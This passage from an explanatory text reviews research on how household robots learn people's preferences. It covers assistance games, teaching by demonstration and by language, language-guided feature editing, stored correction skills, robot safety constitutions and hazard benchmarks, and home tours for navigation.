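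Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a grid where each square's reward depended on how close it was to certain landmarks. In the first half of each game, the person steered the robot. The robot then inferred the rewards by the maximum entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues had used on taxi drivers, and moved on its own from a random square. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides that square's location. The instructive demonstration visited both good areas.

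The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. It measured the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true function (its "regret"), the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the behaviour each would produce. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the paper attributes to the smaller problem being easier to teach.

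A further experiment varied how competent the robot expected its teacher to be. The robot's regret was lowest when it expected moderately noisy behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection can't tell apart the many reward functions for which the same path is best, and the teacher can't help it do so. If the robot allows for some noise, it can use small detours as evidence of which reward function is right.

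The experiments simulated the person with the rule above, which assumes that the teacher knows exactly how the robot will interpret every step. The results show that teaching helps when the teacher understands the learner that well, but they are not evidence that anyone at home would choose such demonstrations.

### A robot that expects teaching

In the grid experiments, the person chose her actions to teach the robot, but the robot assumed she was only doing the task as well as she could. A robot that makes this assumption is called literal. Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot instead interprets her actions as chosen to teach it, much as a listener who hears "some of the milk is left" infers that some of the milk is gone.

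They start from the choice rule in the grinder example, with one important addition:

P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a; θ))

Here b is the robot's current belief, and β is one divided by the temperature, so a higher β means the person acts more consistently. The value Q of her action now includes what the robot will learn from it and do as a result. The robot uses this formula in Bayes' rule to update b. But the formula is circular, since the value of an action depends on how the robot interprets it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions are valuable to her. Fisac and colleagues look for a value and an interpretation that agree, starting with the last step of the task and working backwards.

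The test is a simulated kitchen in which a person wants to cook something but cannot or will not say what. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. In one case, she wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she does nothing. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it concludes that she wants soup and finishes making it. The literal robot sees the same behavior but doesn't work out that she wants soup.

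With four recipes, and a robot that began with no idea which one she wanted, the simulated pairs made the right dish this often:

| How consistent the person is | She ignores the robot's need to learn; literal robot | She teaches; pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very erratic) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A fairly erratic person (β = 2.5) who teaches a pragmatic robot does about as well as a flawless person who ignores what a literal robot has understood. When the teacher is very erratic, teaching hardly helps, because the robot can't easily tell her hints from her mistakes.

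Four recipes was close to the limit for the methods of the time. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed the main bottleneck in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The coordinator from Theorem 1 has to consider every rule that the person might follow. Most of this work is unnecessary because the person knows θ. Once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each of her actions, it can calculate which action is best for her and ignore the other rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still the best possible plan. With two ingredients and three recipes, the time to find it fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes the old method ran out of memory, while the new one needed less than half a second even with six. The new method also doesn't require the person to be rational, as long as the planner knows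 how her choices depend on the value of her options.

Their cooking example illustrates this teaching. A sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat, since both dishes need it. A person who ignores the robot's need to learn may start with bread, but both dishes need that too, so the robot can't infer which one she wants. With three ingredients, literal robots working with people like this failed to make the right dish up to half the time. In the best joint plan, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but it lets the robot infer which dish to make.

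Waiting is a slightly odd signal. If everyone who wants soup starts with tomatoes, then starting with bread should signal a sandwich just as clearly. Several plans seem equally good, but they work only if the person and the robot have the same one in mind. In a starker example from Fisac and colleagues, a person has a blue button and a red one for requesting blue and red objects. Pressing blue for red would work as well as pressing blue for blue, provided the robot expected it. People usually settle on the convention that seems most natural, but a robot would need to know which one that is and can't work it out from the mathematics alone.

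The comparison in Fisac and colleagues' table changes the person and the robot together, so it can't show which of them deserves the credit. Malik and colleagues varied them separately, with three ingredients and four recipes. For robots trained to expect a rational partner, the share of correct dishes was:

| The simulated person | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
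| Teaches, makes some mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Doesn't teach, makes no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Doesn't teach, makes some mistakes | 36% | 38% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the person's teaching. When the person taught, a literal robot did as well as a pragmatic one, presumably because both would infer soup from tomatoes. The exception was a literal robot trained to expect an erratic partner, which made the right dish only 75% of the time even when the person taught without mistakes. On this evidence, the case for cooperation depends more on whether people teach than on whether robots expect them to. The paper's pilot study with 12 people found only a marginal overall advantage for the pragmatic robot. Researchers still dispute whether robots should assume that people are teaching them.

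### Acting before the lesson is over

In the paperclip game, all the learning happens before the work begins, but a robot in a kitchen can mix the two. The robot that starts with the meat is useful before it knows what is for lunch, and it sees what the person does next while it prepares the meat. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares this kind of robot, which plays an assistance game, with one that first learns a reward function and then acts on it. The paper argues that the assistance robot can serve people better because a single policy controls both learning and acting. The robot can begin with whatever is right under every likely objective, put off the steps that depend on which objective is correct, and ask only when the answer would affect what it does next.

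Some of this behaviour appears without anyone designing it. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) trained an artificial agent together with a partner who knew the task. They wanted an alternative to scores, which carry little information, and to demonstrations, which take a lot of effort and may carry more information than the learner needs. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), the trained networks learned to share information, seek it, and answer questions.

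The cooking games had only a handful of possible recipes. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person has a house in mind, and the assistant helps to build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions at each step. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

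A standard method of training by trial and error failed badly. Early in training, almost everything the assistant did was wrong, so it learned that building little or nothing was safest. Laidlaw and colleagues got further by separating prediction from action. Their system, AssistanceZero, has a neural network that predicts what the person will do next and what reward each action is likely to bring. The system then searches through possible sequences of moves, as a chess program does, and picks one that does well on those predictions.

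They tested it with a simulated builder, which they had trained to imitate human players, on 1,000 attempts at houses that the assistant had never seen:

| | Actions by the builder | Share of the house completed | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder alone | 200 | 71% | – |
| With the best version of the standard method | 191 | 74% | 7% |
| With AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% | 27% |

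With the assistant, the builder took 21% fewer actions and completed more of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues then ran a study with real players, who also needed significantly fewer actions when they had the assistant. The players rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human partner. After watching a player outline a foundation, the assistant would dig it out. When it built walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the rest of that layer.

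This is the strongest evidence so far that the approach works outside toy problems. It is less informative about teaching because Laidlaw and colleagues, to keep the problem manageable, assumed that the person's actions depend on the goal and on what is already built, not on what the assistant has understood. Their simulated builder therefore can't respond to a misunderstanding until the assistant misplaces blocks. The gains come from the assistant acting sensibly while it is unsure. A person who set out to teach it might improve the results further, but the experiment doesn't test that.

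### Learning the signals as they go

In most of this work, someone computes the person's and the robot's parts of the plan, or at least the person's, before the robot starts. Nobody does that at home, so the person and the robot would presumably have to learn each other's signals over time, as a couple does after moving in together.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give what they describe as the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee for this situation. The person and the assistant play the same short game n times, and the person's wish may change from round to round. In each round, she acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see how well it turned out. This makes the assistant's task easier than in the original game, where it didn't see the result.

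The guarantee limits regret, which here means the gap between the pair's score and 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies, judged with hindsight, would have scored. The total gap grows no faster than roughly n^(3/4) over n rounds, so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the guaranteed average takes 16 times as many rounds. If one round is one breakfast, the average guaranteed after the first year halves only at the end of the sixteenth. If the two agree at the start on a code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant, the total gap grows only as about √n, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

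Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63%, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. That limit applies to the hardest possible games, and those that arise in ordinary kitchens may be much easier.

Their method has the person's side change its signals rarely and the assistant's side adapt quickly when they change. This is plausible advice for a household too. But the person's side also works out a joint plan from all her past wishes, which people don't do in everyday life. The guarantee further requires that her wishes don't depend on how the rounds go, so it wouldn't cover a woman who starts to want cappuccino because the robot makes it so well.

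### Who the person is assumed to be

All of these methods rely on a model of how a person's actions depend on what she wants. Without an accurate model, the robot will misread her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem in learning by watching. Making the person a teammate gives her a reason to be informative, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the robot must still know what an informative person would do.

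A robot can do harm if it has the wrong model of the person it is helping. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who is still learning what she likes by repeatedly choosing among options, such as unfamiliar coffees, whose rewards she doesn't know. In simulations, a robot that allowed for this learning helped most kinds of learner. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences and chose well, apart from occasional mistakes, sometimes left her worse off than having no robot. If she buys the dark roast three times to decide whether she likes it, such a robot may conclude that she loves it and order more.

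The paper's first author has since become a critic of the whole approach. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* calls it "very weird" that assistance games assume people know their own reward function. It also argues that these games were never widely adopted because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. By 2022, developers had settled on a cruder method, in which people compare a system's outputs and a model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The objection that assistance games are too hard to compute is weaker now that AssistanceZero has handled a complicated setting, though that setting had a clear score and a finished house to aim for. The objection about self-knowledge still stands, because a family may not know whether it wants a robot to tidy the children's room until a robot has done it.

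Another response is to stop inferring rewards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that a robot with a slightly wrong reward function can do serious harm, and proposes that robots instead increase the person's power to affect what happens next. Such a robot might clear the worktop and put the coffee within reach, and it would need much less teaching. But someone who wants to come downstairs to a finished cup, made quietly, needs a robot that has learned this.

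The games also leave out much of what makes a home difficult. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* points out that earlier analyses assumed both players could see the whole state of the world. A real robot can't see through cupboard doors, and the person doesn't know what it did while she was at work. She may skip a lesson because she wrongly thinks the robot saw where she put the filters. None of the experiments used a physical household robot. The grids, kitchens and Minecraft houses were all simulated, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a robot drops the tomatoes and the person thinks it misunderstood her.

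A stranger limitation of the cooking games is that Fisac and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both assume the person doesn't tell the robot which dish she wants. Malik and colleagues do this to reflect how hard people find it to specify what they want. That is a fair description of values, but people can easily name a dish. In any real kitchen, the woman who stands idle for a turn so that the robot will infer she wants a sandwich could ask for one.

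## The case for telling the robot: explanations and warnings

The woman who wants a sandwich can also tell the robot things that are much harder to show than a choice of lunch. She can tell it to keep the coffee grinder, the blender and the vacuum cleaner off before seven because the baby is asleep next door. She can add that Saturdays are different because the baby is at her grandmother's. A robot that only watched would need several weeks to notice the exception for Saturdays, and it might then wrongly conclude that the family likes noise at weekends.

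Telling a robot about a simple preference saves little time compared with letting it watch. In the grinder example, one morning of hand grinding raised the robot's belief that the person values quiet over speed from 0.50 to 0.86, and a second raised it to 0.97. If she tells the robot instead, and such statements are right 95% of the time, the belief rises to 0.95. That is more than the robot learns from one morning of watching but less than it learns from two, and it can easily wait two mornings. Telling is more useful for reasons, exceptions, rules that hold across many chores, and things that must never happen, because these are harder to infer from watching.

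### Rules that are hard to show

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared the two ways of teaching in people. In the first experiment, 208 pairs played a game in which a learner steered a figure around a screen to collect shapes. The shapes were pink or blue, square or triangular, solid or hollow. Some earned a point and others lost one, and only the teacher could see which. After each round, some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learners reported what they thought each of the eight kinds of shape was worth.

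Some rules were simple, such as blue being good and pink bad, while others combined features, so that solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones were good and the rest were bad. Learners who received messages learned more than those who watched demonstrations, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Those who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. A robot could make the same mistake with the grinder if it learned "quiet before seven" and missed the exception for Saturdays.

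*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in simulated agents. Demonstration worked better on easy tasks, and language improved as the tasks got harder. Language also held up better when the teacher was not very competent.

In their second experiment, with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues found that words helped because they named features that both people could see. The researchers hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, who could still see which objects were good. These teachers had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which didn't help in the next round because the objects were in different places. Their learners did much worse, while teachers who demonstrated did as well as before.

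A household robot won't always recognize the features its owner has in mind. "Use the good pan" is useless until the robot knows which pan that is, and the owner may have to point to it. Some skills are also hard to describe. Sumers and colleagues note that people often teach cooking, dance and medical procedures by demonstration. It would be very hard to explain in a chat window how to fold an omelette.

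When the rule combined features, teachers who demonstrated rated the game easy but their learners rated it hard, whereas with messages about visible features both found it easy. In about three quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment, teachers simply scored as many points as possible and left the learner to work out the rule.

### Instructions and descriptions

A sentence can change a robot's behaviour by changing its reward function. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish instructions from descriptions. An instruction, such as "use the hand grinder", gives the robot part of a policy by naming an action. Descriptions such as "noise is very bad" indicate how much something is worth, which is part of the reward function.

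In this model, the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in apprenticeship learning. A description fixes one of the weights, for example by setting noise to −2. The robot discards every candidate reward function that gives noise a different weight, but its beliefs about speed and spills don't change. It then averages over the remaining candidates and mostly picks whatever does well on that average.

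Which kind of sentence helps more depends on how many choices the robot will make after hearing it. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, H, and give the value of a sentence as

U = (1/H) × (reward from the present choice) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward from later choices)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction "use the hand grinder" gets the woman exactly what she wants this morning, worth 3. It doesn't help the robot decide when to vacuum, so later choices average only 1. The description "noise is very bad" is worth 2 this morning, because the robot is still unsure how much she cares about speed, and 2 on average later. Over H choices, the instruction is worth 1 + 2/H per choice and the description is worth 2. The instruction is better for a single choice, they tie at two, and the description is better from three onwards. A robot that stays in her home for years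 will make thousands of choices, so she should mostly describe her preferences.

People seem to grasp this without training. In the paper's experiment, 99 people played guides to tourists picking mushrooms, and chose the most helpful message from a menu of instructions and descriptions. They could see the first patch each tourist would visit, but not the zero, one or three patches that came after it. They mostly gave instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions when there were more. All but three used both.

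A listener can use this habit. When the woman gives an instruction, she is probably thinking of this morning, while a description is probably meant to apply more widely. Sumers and colleagues built a program that inferred from each message both the rewards and how far ahead the guide was thinking. On unseen patches it earned an average of 0.94 per choice, against 0.79 for a program that took the messages literally. Programs that assumed the guide always thought a fixed distance ahead earned 0.83 and 0.91. Interpretation mattered a good deal here, mainly when people gave instructions, whereas in the cooking games it made little difference once the person was teaching.

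Perfect choices would have earned about 1.75, so one sentence got the best listener roughly halfway to that score. Hearing a message first also helped the program learn for itself. Over the next 25 choices, a program that learned by trial and error alone scored 12.1 points below perfect choices, while one that had first heard a message and inferred the horizon scored 9.6 below.

The guides were also more honest than the theory predicted. A speaker who cares only about what the listener does would exaggerate, calling a mildly good mushroom wonderful if that gets the tourist to pick it. The guides regularly chose the accurate message even when an exaggerated one would have worked better. If people talk to robots in the same way, a robot can take "the noise bothers me a little" more or less literally. However, the guides chose their messages from menus, and people who write their own sentences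 may be less exact.

### Telling the robot what to notice

A description can only set the weight of a feature the robot already measures. The robot that matched a woman's averages for time, noise and spills could still startle the cat, because it didn't measure whether the cat was startled. The instruction "Don't startle the cat" has to add that feature to the robot's list.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX that edits the list. In the paper's example, a robot is bringing coffee and its owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX passes the sentence to a language model, which makes three kinds of change:

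1. It checks whether the present features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new one, here the distance from the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
2. It guesses the reason behind the sentence, which is that coffee damages electronics, and widens the feature to include phones and other devices.
3. It removes features that don't matter for this task, such as the distance from a wooden bowl.

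The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature. This division is sensible, because the sentence gives a reason that no demonstration shows, and a demonstration shows how far away the person wants the cup kept. But FLEX follows this division too strictly. If the person says "stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further".

In seven tests on a simulated grid, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 the best. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people then corrected a simulated robot arm by typing. The arm carried coffee near electronics, a lit candle near tissues, or a bowling ball near a wineglass. Each person tried FLEX and two rival methods, each on a different task, with five corrections per task. They rated FLEX better at performing the task, understanding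 what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences than the method that only adds features. Compared with a method that only removes features, FLEX was clearly better only at understanding what they meant.

The paper gives no success rates for these tasks, only scores on the same scale. When the researchers combined the participants' sentences with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence, while the competing methods got worse as corrections accumulated. But the researchers had chosen the preference in advance and showed participants the desired path, so the study tests whether people can describe a difference they can see on a screen, not whether they can put their own wishes into words.

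Widening a feature is also risky. A coffee machine is an electronic device, so a robot that strictly followed "keep coffee away from electronics" would never use one to make coffee. The tests couldn't reveal this problem, because the arm had to avoid every device on the table. The paper acknowledges a related weakness, that the language model's guesses work for widely shared preferences but fail for personal or surprising ones. If she is worried about the laptop because her thesis is on it, and doesn't care about the old phone beside it, FLEX will probably protect both. That would hardly inconvenience her, and she can always tell the robot that the phone doesn't matter.

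### Corrections that the robot keeps

People can also change a robot's skills with words. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a system called ARCHITECT, in which a language model writes a short program for each task out of simple commands such as "move the hand here" and "open the gripper". The robot runs the program, and if it fails, a person says what went wrong and the language model rewrites the program. The model also saves the correction as a written note with sample code, called a skill, and rereads it before every later task.

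One person told the robot to keep lowering a box of pasta until it touched the shelf, and not to let go too high up or finish while still holding the box. The language model turned this into a general procedure for putting anything down on a surface of uncertain height. The robot lowers the object by up to 25 centimetres, stops when it detects a force of about 5 newtons, opens the gripper and backs away. The procedure includes the rule "Never ungrasp before contact." If the person had only demonstrated the movement, the robot would have had to work out that touching the shelf mattered, not the height of that particular shelf.

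Chen and colleagues tested the system on eight tasks with ten attempts at each. An expert first gave it up to five corrections per task. For comparison, they let a vision-language model write the corrections, and they also ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company behind the espresso robot:

| Task | π0.5, no corrections | ARCHITECT, corrections by a model | ARCHITECT, corrections by an expert |
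|---|---|---|---|
| Banana onto plate | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Block into basket | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Baseball into bucket | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Apple and bread into bowl | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 40% | 0% | 70% |
| Closing a drawer | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Folding a cloth | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| Finding a banana under a cloth | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| All attempts | 36% | 38% | 81% |

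π0.5 works so differently that its column says little about the value of words. The difference between the last two columns is more telling, since only the source of the corrections changed. On the two easiest tasks the expert's words added nothing. On most of the others they helped enormously, partly because a person can see that the gripper is letting go too high when the robot's own depth camera is wrong, and knows that a baseball slips if the gripper closes too fast.

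Chen and colleagues also ran a study with six participants, since an expert isn't a typical owner. Each participant took the robot through two tasks, standing a cup upright on a table and then a box of pasta upright on a shelf, under six conditions that switched corrections and stored skills on and off. Without corrections or stored skills, the robot failed the pasta task for all six participants. With skills from the cup task but no corrections during the pasta task, it succeeded for four of them. When participants could also correct it during the pasta task, the stored skills reduced the number of corrections it needed from 4.67 per trial to 0.83, and three participants didn't have to correct it at all.

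This is encouraging, but six people is very few. Even if the stored skills made no difference, the four changed results would all be in the same direction by chance about one time in eight. The tasks were also similar by design, so the study doesn't show whether lessons about cups help with laundry.

ARCHITECT coped well with loose wording. π0.5 could put an apple in a pan when told "Put the red apple in the pan", but failed when told "Onto the pan, place the apple". ARCHITECT managed both. It even completed the task when told only "Put the apple away", although the intended place was still the pan, and few families store apples in a pan. A language model can resolve a vague instruction by choosing the most likely meaning in the scene, which worked in this test but is a poor way to learn where a particular family keeps its fruit.

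Three of the six participants gave only one correction during the cup task, and for two of those three the robot then failed with the pasta box. Chen and colleagues explain that the robot sometimes got a good grip by luck. When it did, nobody corrected it, so it had no stored advice to use later when its grip was poor. Someone who teaches only by correction has to wait for the robot to make a mistake, which is acceptable when the mistake involves a box of pasta but not when it could cause a fire.

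### The pot on the hot plate

A person can warn a robot about a danger before it causes an accident. The warning in the original coffee example is about a pot left too long on the hot plate.

Suppose the woman carries the pot to the table as soon as the coffee is ready, because that is where she drinks it. She would do this whether or not the hot plate could damage the pot. The robot starts with even odds that it could. If p is the probability that she removes the pot promptly on any given morning, then after a hundred such mornings the robot's belief that the pot is at risk is

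0.5 × p¹⁰⁰ / (0.5 × p¹⁰⁰ + 0.5 × p¹⁰⁰) = 0.5

It has learned nothing, because her behaviour is equally probable either way. Now she says, "Don't leave it on there, the glass cracks." Suppose she is 95% reliable, in the sense that she would say this with a probability of 0.95 if it were true and 0.05 if it weren't. The belief becomes

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

One sentence can warn a robot about a danger it may not have seen in a hundred mornings of watching. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers et al.) explains that a speaker can refer to things that aren't present, including rare dangers the listener has never met, such as poisonous mushrooms. The speaker can also say what to do if the danger arises anyway, such as letting hot glass cool before running cold water into it.

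The example slightly understates what a robot can learn by watching, because it assumes that she loses nothing by removing the pot. When people give something up to take a precaution, a robot can infer a constraint from what they never do. It works out how they would behave if everything were allowed, then looks for tempting options that they consistently pass up. Suppose she likes a second cup, and leaving the pot on the plate would keep it warm. She would leave it there on 60% of mornings if that were harmless, but on only 1% if it were dangerous. The robot sees her take the pot off five mornings in a row and reheat her second cup each time. The probability of that is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, if the plate is harmless, and 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, if it is dangerous. The robot's belief that she is avoiding a danger rises from 0.50 to 0.99.

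So the robot can learn by watching that something is off limits, provided it knows what she would have gained by doing it. It still can't tell whether she is protecting the pot, saving electricity, or avoiding the taste of stewed coffee. If she is protecting the pot, the robot should take it off the heat even when she has gone out, but if she just dislikes the taste, it doesn't need to. The robot also can't tell a strict rule from a strong preference, since she would follow either one for five mornings.

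This difference matters because a reward function allows any outcome to be traded for enough of another. Suppose she values leaving the pot on the plate while the robot empties the dishwasher at 0.2 and a cracked pot at −10, and the robot estimates a 1% chance of a crack. The expected loss is 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 gained, so the robot leaves the pot there. She would want this if the robot's numbers are right. But the 1% is a guess, and if the real chance is 5%, the expected loss is 0.5 and leaving the pot is the wrong choice. A rule that the pot must come off when the coffee is ready doesn't depend on the guess. Such a rule is perhaps overcautious for a coffee pot, but most people would prefer one for a gas ring near a tea towel.

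### Warnings taken too broadly

A robot could obey "don't leave the pot on the hot plate" by never putting the pot there, which would avoid the danger but also prevent it from making coffee. Although rules are easy to give, they are hard to word well because the person giving one is thinking of a single danger and doesn't list the cases where the rule shouldn't apply.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied rules of this kind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They use "constitution" to mean a list of safety rules in ordinary language, which they place before every request to the model that controls the robot. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. The model rejects the instruction, cites a rule about fire hazards, and proposes turning off the stove first.

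In one study, a language model repaired rules for robots that were too broad. The model generates a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to allow for it, and repeats this until it can't find another. One example is Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being, which would stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut. The repaired version requires the robot to minimise harm. For one set of rules, such amendments raised agreement with people's judgements about which instructions were undesirable from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best set of rules reached 84.3%, higher than rules written by people or no rules.

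Applied to the hot plate, the method might first limit the rule to the time after brewing, since the pot has to be on the plate while the coffee brews. It might then add an exception for when she is coming back for a second cup in five minutes. This is useful up to a point, but Sermanet and colleagues found that after ten rounds the rules tended to become general and wordy. A rule that told the robot to balance the warmth of the coffee against the risk of damage would leave the robot to make the decision that the warning was supposed to settle.

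The simplest remedy is for her to give a reason. If she says, "The glass cracks if the pot boils dry," the robot can infer that a full pot is fine for a few minutes, that an empty one isn't, and that the same danger applies to the glass saucepan. Her explanation makes most of the amendments unnecessary and gives the robot knowledge of this particular pot.

### What robots already know about hazards

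A language model that runs a robot has probably been trained on text about cracked coffee pots. If the robot starts out 95% sure that the hot plate is dangerous, her warning raises that only to 99.7%. The original example dates from 2016, when no robot had this kind of background knowledge, so the argument for warnings about common dangers is much weaker now.

How much it has weakened depends on how well these models recognise danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested the leading models of September 2025 on ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the Google DeepMind benchmark. They based its scenes on reports from American hospital emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, judge its severity, and predict whether telling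 the grandmother would help.

From written descriptions like this one, the three best models named the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for whether an action would make things safer and 66% for how severe the remaining danger would be. They also did worse when the scene was a video, by 27% for one leading model and 40% for another. The smaller, faster versions that a robot could run on board generally did worse than the large ones.

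The test most relevant to verbal rules used still images. The researchers told each model about a robot's limits, for example that it couldn't lift anything over 20 kilograms, and asked it to point to objects the robot could handle safely. The models pointed to something that broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They couldn't reliably connect the rule to what was in the picture. Models given extra training on this kind of reasoning did better than all the others tested.

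These results are a year old, and newer models have probably improved on them. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a robot's planning model manages safety and resolves uncertainty during a task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims that the company's latest robot model is significantly better at following safety instructions and staying safe near people. Google designed some of the tests behind these claims.

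Even if robots came to recognise every ordinary hazard, Sermanet and colleagues would still give them written rules. Smaller models may lack the common sense of larger ones, and people can read a rule, change it, and check which one the robot applied. A model also could not learn from reading that the handle of a particular pot is loose, that the socket by the sink trips the fuse, or that the boy next door, who comes round on Thursdays, is allergic to nuts.

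However, people who teach in words leave things out. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier experiment with a similar game, many teachers told the learner at once which objects were most valuable, but didn't mention that triangles were worthless until later, if at all. The paper points out that a teacher who uses words has to guess what the learner doesn't know. The things people forget to mention are often obvious, and a language model's common sense can supply many of them. The woman can then concentrate on telling the robot what common sense can't supply, such as the loose handle.

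She may also forget to mention the handle, because she has held the pot carefully for so long that she no longer thinks about it. How much her silence should reassure the robot depends on how often it expects her to speak up. Suppose it starts with even odds that the handle is dangerous. If it assumes that she would mention a dangerous handle 95% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time, her silence lowers its belief in the danger from 0.50 to 0.05. If she actually mentions only about one hazard in ten, and raises a false alarm about one safe handle in 200, her silence should lower the belief only to 0.48. A warning would be just as strong evidence as before, because she is still 19 times as likely to give one when the handle is dangerous as when it is safe. The robot therefore shouldn't treat everything she hasn't mentioned as safe. It could test the handle gently or ask her.

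## Showing the robot where things are kept and answering its questions

Where things go and who owns them are facts about one home, so the robot has to learn them from the house or from the people who live in it. A language model's general training data may include the fact that glass coffee pots crack, but not that a particular family keeps its spare coffee above the fridge, behind the flour.

Watching works well for learning where people keep things they use every day, but badly for things they rarely need, such as the spare coffee. Suppose there is a 1 in 30 chance each day that the woman opens that cupboard. The chance that the robot sees her open it in the first week is 1 − (29/30)⁷, or about 21%, and there is a 36% chance that it still hasn't seen inside after a month. Learning where the fuse box is could take years. The woman could show the robot the coffee in five seconds by opening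 the cupboard and pointing.

### A tour of the house

Chai, Cakmak and Sidner imagine the day a family's robot arrives. An employee of the manufacturer starts its training by driving it from room to room so that it can build a map. Chiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mobility VLA*, describe a Google DeepMind system in which the owner can do this with a phone. It works in four steps:

1. Someone films a walk through the building, or drives the robot around by remote control. They can attach remarks to particular moments, such as "Lewis' desk".
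2. Software works out where the camera was in each frame. It links each frame to others that lie ahead of it and within two metres, which gives a map of possible routes.
3. A person asks a question, such as "Where should I return this?" while holding up a plastic bin. A vision-language model receives the whole tour, the remarks, the question and the robot's current view, and picks the frame that best answers the question.
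4. The robot works out where it is on the map, finds the shortest route to that frame and drives there.

In a large office, the robot reached the right place in 80% of trials, both for plain requests and for those that needed some reasoning, such as where to store something out of sight. The success rate was 85% when the request included a picture, but only 40% when it concerned a small object such as hand sanitiser. Every failure came from choosing the wrong frame of the tour video. The robot always drove successfully to the place it had chosen, even though the tour was months old and people had since moved the furniture. In a home-like space, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials after a 75-second tour filmed on a phone, though the trials covered only five different requests.

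The 40% figure is the most worrying one for a kitchen, because items like coffee filters are small. Chiang and colleagues attribute it to the limited resolution of the video. Their model dates from 2024 and took 10 to 30 seconds to answer, and current models would probably be more accurate and faster. The person giving the tour would still have to open cupboard doors so that the video shows what is inside.

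She also has to say whose things are whose. In one test, Lewis and a visitor each asked for a temporary desk, and the robot took them to different ones because the tour included remarks about both desks. The robot couldn't have learned from the pictures alone which desk was for whom.

A tour also goes out of date. The system could answer questions such as "Where did I leave my coaster?", but that answer is right only until someone moves the coaster. A tour is a good way to teach a robot about cupboards because they stay in the same place.

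### Rules for putting things away

Showing a robot where every item goes is tedious, so *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) had people type a few examples. If yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts go in the closet, a language model summarises this as light clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It can then infer that navy socks go in the closet, although no example mentioned them.

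They tested this on 96 written scenarios, with two examples for each place where things could go:

| What the language model had to go on | New objects assigned to the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The examples | 78.5% |
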